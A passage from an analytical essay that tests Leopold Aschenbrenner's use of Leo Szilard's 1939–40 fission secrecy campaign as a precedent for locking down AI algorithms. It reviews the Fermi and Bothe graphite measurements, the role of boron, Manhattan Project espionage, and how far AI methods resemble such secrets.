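# Aschenbrenner's Szilard analogy for keeping AI algorithms secret

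## The argument and the secrecy campaign of 1939–40

In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, because he feared that German scientists would use it to build an atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner cites that campaign as a precedent for keeping AI algorithms secret. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and has said publicly that the company dismissed him in spring 2024, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will overtake human experts within the decade and will then determine the military balance between the United States and China. He complains that American AI laboratories leave their research open to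 any competent spy.

### What Aschenbrenner wants to protect

The security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", covers two things a spy could steal, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a finished AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished research methods that let a laboratory train better models, or train them with less computing power.

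For now, Aschenbrenner worries more about algorithmic secrets than about model weights. The weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have been of little use to China without the methods used to build it. He thinks weights will become a valuable target once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. But the laboratories were already working out how to build such a model in 2024, and a thief could reuse their methods in every later training run. There was also more to steal than before, because the laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, when the leading ones stopped.

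Aschenbrenner measures the value of the secrets in computing power. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that pace, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to a cluster of chips ten times larger, and a four-year lead to one a hundred times larger, which fits his estimate that well-kept secrets could be worth 10x to 100x. American export controls on chips, by comparison, raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs by perhaps 3x. He acknowledges that these are rough extrapolations from a trend. He adds that the multipliers leave out the laboratories' growing shortage of text to train on. If one laboratory found a way around that limit, he argues, a rival without the method could not make up for it with any number of chips.

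Aschenbrenner wants security tightened in two stages. First, AI laboratories should immediately copy the habits of secretive hedge funds. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, so it can vet them, monitor them closely and compartmentalise their work, so that each researcher knows only what their own task requires. He cites quantitative trading firms as proof that this can work, since an employee could give away a firm's whole edge in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep it. Later, when Chinese intelligence turns its full force on AI, he wants security that only a government can supply, including clearances, research in rooms built for classified work, data centres with no link to outside networks, and test attacks by the National Security Agency. He concedes that all this would slow research somewhat, but he expected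 the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months without it.

The atomic bomb is more than an illustration for him. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, also in June 2024, he said that the position to aim for resembles that of the United States building the bomb with the German project years behind, because a country with that much of a lead has room to make the technology safe. The graphite story, which takes up a few short paragraphs near the end of the chapter, is his account of how secrecy opened such a gap. His argument from it runs in four steps:

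1. American physicists withheld a measurement on graphite in time to keep it from Germany.
2. Without that measurement the German programme could not correct an error of its own, and took the wrong path.
3. Breakthroughs in AI algorithms are secrets of the same kind.
4. Laboratories should therefore lock them down, despite the cost to open science.

He tells the history outright and leaves the likeness between graphite and algorithms mostly to the reader.

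When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. The released neutrons are fast, but slow ones split uranium more readily, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down. A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. Physicists express a material's tendency to absorb neutrons as its absorption cross section, and in 1939 nobody had a reliable figure for carbon, the element that makes up graphite.

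### The pact that failed, 1935–39

Szilard thought of the chain reaction before anyone knew of a process that could produce one. He had the idea on a London street in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the participants' papers and on interviews, describes a letter Szilard wrote in 1935 to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Szilard proposed that physicists share results "in the dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would find this premature until it was too late.

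British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and they found secrecy in science alien. They also thought that his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, defended the sceptics on the grounds that nobody had yet discovered fission and that the patent relied on a nuclear process no experiment had shown to exist. He thought Szilard wanted the patent to catch the attention of British military officials and did not expect it to stop the Germans.

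News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He saw at once that a chain reaction depended on whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons, and he wanted the answer kept from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University and himself a refugee from Fascist Italy, was the man most likely to find it. Szilard sent his warning through their colleague Isidor Rabi, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" In taped recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Pressed for a number, he said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if one may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean taking precautions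 as though the chain reaction would happen.

The other likely discoverer was Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who had offered Szilard the use of his laboratory's accelerator for an experiment in November 1937. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to tell him that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publications on fission, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Szilard said the letter's only purpose was to explain a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French group concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

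By then two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard and Walter Zinn, had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later in Washington, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he said he would go along with the majority and agreed to ask the journal to wait. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the most important result, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

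While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends tried to arrange the pact anyway. One evening several of them put the case to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, who was visiting the United States. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. He also thought that nobody could keep truly important results from military experts, especially now that the subject was public. Teller later remembered Bohr objecting more strongly that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". Aschenbrenner quotes this objection at the head of his chapter but does not mention that Bohr then agreed to cooperate. Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without consulting him, although he apparently did not send it straight away.

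On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist in the group, cabled a plan to Paris and Manchester. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to protect their claim to have been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Weisskopf and his colleagues also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

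Only the French had yet to agree. Around 5 April Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, cabled that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, because a press agency had already reported the Carnegie group's work on neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect, neutrons that appear seconds after fission. In his final reply, Joliot said he favored publishing now.

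Weart gathered the French group's reasons for rejecting the pact from their later testimony, and most of them were reasonable. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and that industrial power was much nearer. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for that work. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have persuaded them more. They also thought that even if everyone honoured the pact, copies of the unpublished papers would circulate in four countries and probably reach Germany. Later in April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with an accord in principle, but that it would work only if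 it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

Pegram, who knew little about the progress of the negotiations, decided that Columbia should publish. Szilard believed that a mistake had been decisive. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and took this as proof that they had spread, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber under a promise of secrecy.

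The damage came with the next French paper, which *Nature* printed on 22 April. It put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson read it and decided to alert his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Official uranium research in both countries began with these approaches, and Soviet physicists may have responded to the paper too. Weart judges that Szilard's group had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because the existence of the neutrons was already in print when Weisskopf sent his cables, and the pact could have hidden only how many there were.

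### Papers held back in 1940

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in France, Germany and Britain to stop publishing on fission, which persuasion had failed to do. The United States was neutral, and American journals continued to publish fission research. President Roosevelt had set up a small Uranium Committee that autumn, after Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to him, and Szilard hoped it would take up secrecy. He suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The committee took no action on secrecy.

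Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper with calculations showing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. In a covering letter of 6 February he asked Tate not to print it until he sent a telegram releasing it. Weart treats this as self-censorship, an agreement or decision among scientists to withhold results without legal compulsion, and it did become that. But Szilard, the best-known advocate of secrecy in American physics, says in his recollections that he also wanted to use the prospect of publication to get the government's attention. He was exasperated that Washington had gone quiet, and he planned to publish unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein passed the threat along in March.

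Szilard's efforts partly succeeded. The Uranium Committee met again on 27 April 1940, but on secrecy he got only a suggestion from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, that the physicists could censor themselves as they saw fit. At about the same time, Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

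Anderson and Fermi were then finishing the graphite measurement that is central to Aschenbrenner's story. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) dates it to April 1940. Using four short tons of commercial graphite, Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite a promising moderator. News of the result had reached the White House by 15 May, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945. The result was encouraging but not conclusive. In an August 1940 memorandum that Smyth quotes, Pegram wrote that the spring's experiments had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible.

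Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that the value "ought not to be made public". Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. The next time Szilard visited, Fermi said that Pegram had come to see him and was against publication. Fermi gave in, and the value was not published.

Aschenbrenner's version differs from this in three places. First, he puts the measurement in the fall of 1940, apparently following Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which he cites for the episode. Weart, Park and colleagues, and Szilard all put it in the spring. The date matters because by the autumn American physicists had a committee that screened fission papers, and it would have had to clear Fermi's figure for publication. In the spring, only a few people at Columbia decided whether the figure went to the *Physical Review*.

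Aschenbrenner also writes that further appeals won Fermi over, which suggests that Szilard's persistence persuaded him. By Szilard's own account, he had run out of things to say, and Pegram persuaded Fermi instead. Pegram had himself decided a year earlier that everything should be published.

Aschenbrenner's last slip is to call graphite "a viable moderator for a bomb". A bomb has no moderator. It depends on fast neutrons in a mass of nearly pure plutonium or uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. Graphite is a moderator for reactors, and it matters for weapons because a reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium. Neither Fermi nor Szilard had thought of that when Pegram spoke to Fermi.

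At the end of May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. It argued that uranium-238, the common form, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change by steps into a new element, which should itself undergo fission. Szilard realised, as Turner had not, that this was the easiest route to a bomb. He answered at once that his own reactor paper was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

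Nobody had thought to warn the physicists at Berkeley. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported making neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first and most essential step in the sequence that Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission. Anyone who read the letter with a reactor in mind could have worked out the rest of the sequence, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

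Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had come to favour secrecy through long conversations with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, proposed a remedy. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and suggested there that a committee review sensitive papers before publication. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June. By June, as the French army collapsed, Breit was writing to journal editors. They sent him uranium papers they were unsure about publishing, and he circulated these by post to a small group that decided which to withhold. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This addressed the concern about credit that had influenced the French.

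Physicists who had resisted now agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months before. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, and Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. Some of the later silence, however, arose because most of the likely authors had moved into war work and stopped writing papers. The silence was also conspicuous. During the war TIME reported that the journals had adopted voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

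The first step of Aschenbrenner's argument holds for the graphite figure, because Fermi's number was still unpublished when Walther Bothe made his own graphite measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. The wider campaign failed in 1939, when the French results persuaded officials in Britain and Germany that uranium was worth a programme, but partly succeeded in 1940, when the secrets were details of how to make a reactor work. The 1940 success came without the apparatus that Aschenbrenner wants for AI. No agency vetted or monitored anyone, and the government's only contribution was Bowen's advice that the physicists handle secrecy themselves. A department head, journal editors and a few authors willing to delay publication carried out the campaign.

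## Whether the withheld graphite result misled Germany

The second step of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a measurement made in Heidelberg in January 1941, from which Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor. Fermi had kept his much lower value secret, so they could not check their result against it. The Uranverein ("Uranium Club"), Germany's wartime uranium research programme, then relied on heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Aschenbrenner believes this wrong turn doomed the German effort.

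Aschenbrenner was repeating a standard account. Weart wrote that publishing the carbon value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Richard Rhodes, whose history Aschenbrenner cites, said in a 2016 interview that the measurement may have diverted the German programme, and that the Germans evidently did not understand that they needed pure graphite. The Nuclear Museum still repeats the story in its online profile of Bothe. Much of the story goes back to Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist. In 1947 Heisenberg attributed the rejection of graphite to either neglected impurities or faulty theory. By 1967 he was blaming Bothe, saying that Bothe had left air between the graphite blocks and that nitrogen in the air had absorbed neutrons.

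Park and colleagues translated the relevant wartime reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. They conclude that Bothe's graphite really was unfit for a reactor and that Germany had no practical way to make better graphite. The journal version of their paper came out in June 2025, a year after *Situational Awareness*.

### What Bothe measured

A cross section is an area, as though the nucleus were a target for the neutron. It is measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or millibarns, which are thousandths of a barn. Carbon's scattering cross section, σ_s, for neutrons that bounce off, is nearly 5 barns. Its absorption cross section, σ_a, is only about 3 millibarns, so a slow neutron in pure carbon bounces more than a thousand times, on average, before a nucleus absorbs it.

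Absorption this weak is hard to measure directly. Bothe instead measured the diffusion length, L, which expresses how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. If neutrons enter through a flat surface, their density falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each length L. With N for the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, the absorption cross section follows from

σ_a = 1 / (3 N² σ_s L²).

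A shorter diffusion length means stronger absorption. The formula also requires a value for scattering, and any error there carries over into the answer.

Bothe and Jensen built a sphere 110 cm across from blocks of Siemens electrographite, probably the purest carbon anyone in Germany made in bulk. They put a neutron source at the centre and lowered the sphere into a tank of water. The experiment depended on counting the neutrons that slowed down in the water and drifted back into the graphite. To separate these from neutrons that had slowed down inside the sphere, they took readings with and without a layer of cadmium around the graphite and subtracted one from the other, since cadmium blocks slow neutrons. Detectors left overnight recorded 1.36 times as many returning neutrons 50 cm from the centre as at 6 cm. The density of these neutrons should vary with distance r from the centre as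 (L/r) sinh(r/L), where L is the diffusion length, so the measured ratio gives an L of 36 cm, give or take 2 cm. Heisenberg had predicted an absorption cross section of 3 millibarns, which would have meant a diffusion length of 61 cm and a ratio of only about 1.11.

The graphite contained about 8.4 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, and Bothe took Heisenberg's figure of 4 barns for scattering. The formula then gives

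σ_a = 1 / (3 × (8.4 × 10²²)² × 4 × 10⁻²⁴ × 36²) ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²,

or about 9 millibarns. Park and colleagues, who round slightly differently, put it at 9.2.

The scattering figure, from a 1935 measurement at Columbia that Fermi also relied on, was too low. A modern simulation of neutrons diffusing through graphite gives 4.93 barns. With that value and an unrounded diffusion length of 35.4 cm, Park and colleagues get 7.7 millibarns.

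These figures are for the graphite including its impurities. To find the value for carbon itself, Bothe burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 g of ash into a disc and measured what share of neutrons it absorbed. If impurities had caused all the extra absorption, the disc should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7 per cent. He therefore attributed about 1.7 millibarns to impurities and the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to carbon. The modern value for carbon is 3.15 millibarns.

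Bothe was badly wrong about carbon because he missed an impurity, boron, which absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million spoil graphite for a reactor. He had reasons to overlook it. A Berlin spectroscopist, Hermann Schüler, had found no boron in an earlier graphite sample. Bothe also reasoned that any impurity that survived Siemens's graphite furnace could not have boiled away when the graphite was burned at a much lower temperature. But boron atoms trapped in the graphite crystals combine with oxygen during burning and escape as gas, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

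Fermi's measurement was no better. His April 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns, which Szilard fought to keep secret, is close to the modern 3.15, but almost certainly by accident. He used ordinary commercial graphite and made no allowance for boron. In 1942 his group measured the two brands he might have used and got 6.4 and 6.7 millibarns, and it put pure carbon at 4.9. Park and colleagues trace the low 1940 figure to Fermi's use of cadmium, which also stops some faster neutrons that he counted as slow.

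| Source of the figure | What it describes | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg, estimate, December 1939 | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
| Höcker, calculation, April 1940 | Limit for a carbon reactor | 7.8 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Siemens graphite | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Pure carbon | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Fermi's group, 1942 | Pure carbon | 4.9 |
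| Park and colleagues, recalculation | Siemens graphite | 7.7 |
| Park and colleagues, simulation | Pure carbon | 3.15 |

The limit in the table comes from Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in the Uranverein. He calculated that in a reactor of alternating uranium and carbon layers, neutrons would stop multiplying if carbon's absorption reached 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's graphite was over the limit, and his figure for pure carbon was too close to it to be useful. The corrected value of 7.7 is just under the limit, but it would leave almost no gain in neutrons. Höcker also used the old scattering value, so the comparison is rough.

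### Boron and coke

German physicists knew about the danger of boron well before Bothe's test. In March 1940 Georg Joos, at Göttingen, told the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the Uranverein, that carbon was the most promising moderator but had to be extremely pure. He called boron the most dangerous impurity and thought one atom per million was just about tolerable. This contradicts Rhodes's remark that the Germans did not understand the need for purity. Joos's group had tried and failed to drive the boron out of graphite with a current of 300 amps. Of the materials they tested, only carbon made from sugar or starch was pure enough.

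Joos's colleague Wilhelm Hanle, who had made those boron measurements, then found the flaw in Bothe's reasoning without any American data. He examined the graphite Bothe had used and in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, reported between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million. He calculated that 9 per million would account for the whole gap between Bothe's figure for carbon and Heisenberg's. He suggested that some of the boron had escaped as boron monoxide during burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to between 6 and 8 per million.

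Park and colleagues tested Hanle's result by simulating otherwise pure carbon with 7 boron atoms and 0.1 cadmium atoms per million. The simulated material had an absorption cross section of 7.7 millibarns, almost exactly their corrected value for Bothe's graphite. Carbon contributes 3.15 of this, boron about 4.3 and cadmium the rest. The measurements are too imprecise to expect so close a match, since Bothe's error of 2 cm in the diffusion length makes his value uncertain by nearly a millibarn either way, and Hanle was working at the limit of what his instruments could detect. But two independent methods indicate the same large amount of boron, which leaves no absorption to be explained by Heisenberg's air gaps.

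Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. The Ordnance Office passed reports on only to those it thought needed them, and in a 1944 article Bothe still mentioned boron only as a small possibility. But the Ordnance Office did know. In its review of the programme, dated 28 February 1942, it acknowledged that the graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe had reported. It rejected graphite anyway because it considered it "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". This is the strongest evidence against Aschenbrenner's second step, because the officials who ruled graphite out already had the correction that Fermi's figure was supposed to supply.

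Whether they were right about purity depends on the coke that manufacturers bake into graphite. Coke is the carbon-rich residue from heating coal or oil, and petroleum coke gives the purest graphite. Siemens had imported petroleum coke from the United States, but the imports stopped in January 1940, and during the war the company used various coal-based cokes instead. All coke was scarce because the steel industry needed it. Heating graphite to about 3,000°C removes most metals but not boron, and the chlorine gas process that removes boron dates from 1947.

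The Americans only just succeeded, even with the best petroleum coke in the world. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, the worst graphite the Americans considered had an absorption cross-section of 5.5 millibarns, against 7.7 for the Siemens product. A better grade, at 4.5, was made with very pure coke from the Kendall oil company in Pennsylvania. In May 1942 Fermi tested a pile built with it and found a multiplication factor of 0.995, just below the minimum of 1 needed for a chain reaction. Still purer graphite from the same coke, at 4.1 millibarns, went into the reactor that worked in December 1942. To make it, the government took over the production capacity of the largest American manufacturer, which had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The uranium and its arrangement mattered too, but with margins this thin, graphite at 7.7 millibarns was hopeless for any reactor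 of practical size.

Siemens's head offices ended up in the Soviet zone, and few internal records of its raw materials survive, so Park and colleagues cannot rule out that Germany could have obtained some cleaner coke. They do show that nobody in the German programme had found any.

Other specialists have so far accepted Park and colleagues' conclusion. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", which is fair for the graphite he tested but not for carbon itself. Their support is not fully independent, since Reed commented on Park and colleagues' paper before publication. They add that heavy water suited Germany because it occupied Norway, which had the world's only large plant, in 1940 and did not pay for deliveries. A heavy-water reactor is also compact, so it would have been easier to shelter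 from bombs in a cavern or fit into a submarine. They date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 but say it rested on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. If the date is right, Bothe's result cannot have caused the choice. But Bothe was still urging the Army to try carbon in June 1940, so the question was evidently not closed.

### If Fermi had published

If the *Physical Review* had printed Fermi's graphite result of 3.0 millibarns in the summer of 1940, it would very probably have reached Bothe, whose own 1944 article cites a *Physical Review* paper from 1941. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives a reason to think nobody in Germany would have noticed. He writes that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the same journal that year, and that the countries that could have used it apparently overlooked it. But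 he does not identify the paper, and Weart says that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator. Ord also thinks the Berkeley letter on neptunium went unnoticed, but according to Popp and colleagues, German physicists read it in June 1940, and it corrected an idea of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's about which new element could serve in a bomb.

Fermi's withheld measurement would also have been useful to Bothe. In his 1941 report, Bothe compared his value for carbon with earlier work and found no conflict, but the best outside measurement he could cite, from 1937, gave only an upper limit of 10 millibarns. If he had known Fermi's value, which agreed with Heisenberg's prediction, he would have had to explain why his own was more than twice as high, and boron was the obvious possible cause. Aschenbrenner's account is right on this point, since Bothe lacked a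 figure that would have exposed his error.

A correction in 1940 could have mattered more than Hanle's did in 1941. Germany was winning the war and the Army did not yet insist on quick results, so there was time to look for purer carbon. A former director of the Siemens graphite works wrote to Heisenberg in 1947 that his company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably true, and that the authorities had not been interested enough. But Park and colleagues suspect that the director was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have left the boron in place. The director was also referring to material for experiments, whereas the first American reactor took about 350 tonnes of graphite. A pure sample would have corrected Bothe's value for carbon, but it would not have given Germany the means to build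 a reactor.

The figure of 3.0 millibarns would not have been new to the Uranverein either. Heisenberg was already using it in February 1940, when he doubted that even pure carbon would work but thought that arranging the uranium in layers might help. Höcker assumed it too, and found that heavy water would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon. In June 1940 Bothe reported, from a first test on cruder graphite, that pure carbon might absorb even less than 3 millibarns. Fermi's name would have made the figure more credible, but his result would not have shown the Germans how to deal with boron, because the Americans did not know either. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and was as puzzled as Bothe by how little the ash absorbed. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, the company that had analysed the graphite for him, dismissed the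 idea. A month later Szilard thought heavy water and beryllium more promising than graphite.

Publishing Fermi's result might even have harmed the German program. The result implied that ordinary commercial graphite was good enough for a reactor, which was false even in America. If the Uranverein had believed it, they might have spent scarce coke and uranium on piles that could not work. Uranium supply was also a constraint, because a graphite reactor needs far more uranium than a heavy-water one. According to Popp and colleagues, Germany made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while the first American reactor used 5.6 tonnes of metal and 36 tonnes of oxide.

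Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb. Popp and colleagues think a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable if a determined programme had begun by mid-1940, but no such programme existed. Nobody in the Uranverein worked out how a bomb would function, and although the Army's 1942 review praised plutonium as an explosive, its technical chapters reported no work on it. The historian Mark Walker takes a more generous view of how hard the scientists tried. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), he describes how they explained their failure while interned in England in 1945. They said they had not believed a bomb was possible during the war, and Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 workers. They had reasons to excuse themselves, and Walker treats part of what they said as the making of a legend, but none of the explanations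 he reports from those conversations depends on graphite.

Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, assessed Szilard's influence in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her findings, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have made little difference in the end because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Her assessment covers all of Szilard's efforts, including the papers on reactors and plutonium that he helped to suppress. Withholding the graphite figure probably had less effect on its own, because it left Bothe with a false belief about carbon in a country that had no graphite fit for a reactor.

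## Whether AI algorithms are the same kind of secret

Even if the graphite figure made little difference in Germany, AI algorithms could still be worth hiding. Aschenbrenner's third step is that these algorithms are the same kind of secret as Fermi's measurement. The two cases differ in several ways, some of which help his argument.

### From publication to theft

Szilard asked physicists and editors to delay publication, which would not prevent the leaks that worry Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner says the leading AI laboratories had already stopped publishing by 2024, and he worries instead about spies, loose talk at parties and Chinese companies hiring away staff. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone credited on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

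The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent because it had guards, vetting and compartmentalisation. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on histories of the Soviet bomb and on Soviet intelligence records, cites Wellerstein's judgement that the project's security worked against the Axis powers but failed against the Soviet Union.

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Moscow received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which reassured Soviet leaders that the FBI had not planted it. The two most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, also reported on methods of separating uranium-235. Others supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29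 August 1949, was a copy of the American one.

Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language history of the project, thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so it saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because the scientists checked everything the spies sent, but he grants that it "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view, reasonably arguing that checking a design is easier than inventing one.

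This history supports Aschenbrenner's fear of theft more than his confidence in the remedy. The Manhattan Project had the state protection he wants AI laboratories to have eventually, and it still lost its most valuable design. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. Holloway adds that Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen material because they were already advanced. The same is probably true of Chinese AI researchers, who could use stolen methods quickly but could also work out many of them themselves.

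### One number and many methods

Fermi's result was a single number that a handful of people at Columbia knew, and it would have helped Germany mainly by exposing one mistake. An AI laboratory produces new methods continually. Aschenbrenner says thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important ones in 2024. He proposes that only dozens should know how to implement a given breakthrough, but concedes that more people would have to know the basic idea.

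Aschenbrenner's comparison with quantitative trading firms suggests that private companies can protect ideas that are easy to explain. But his evidence is anecdotal, and AI laboratories have a harder task because, unlike trading firms, they sell outsiders access to the systems they want to protect, and rivals can learn from the models' answers.

How much a spy could steal also depends on what drives AI progress. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that simple, abstract ideas are the easiest to steal, so spying matters most if AI advances through a few key insights. If progress comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, there is less worth stealing. Some of the most valuable knowledge is hard to write down, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. A rival can get that knowledge by hiring the researcher, so ByteDance's recruiting emails are at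 least as worrying as a stolen file.

A continuing stream of methods is harder to guard than one number, but a single theft does less lasting damage. At Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of progress, a thief who took everything once and then learned nothing new would again be threefold behind within a year. A spy who stayed in place, however, would collect the new methods too. The staff of an AI laboratory would also have to keep quiet for years, even after leaving for other jobs, whereas Fermi's colleagues had to keep quiet about one result.

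### Rediscovery

A secret gives its owner a lead only until someone else makes the same discovery. In nuclear physics, that often happened quickly. Within about a week of hearing about fission, several physicists saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Turner's paper on the element later named plutonium was withheld from May 1940, but by July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had told the German Army that a reactor could produce a new explosive. He had some help from Berkeley's letter on neptunium, which had appeared in June.

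The best-known comparable case in AI is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The method was close to the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Three months earlier, he had listed reinforcement learning among the likely ways around the shortage of training text.

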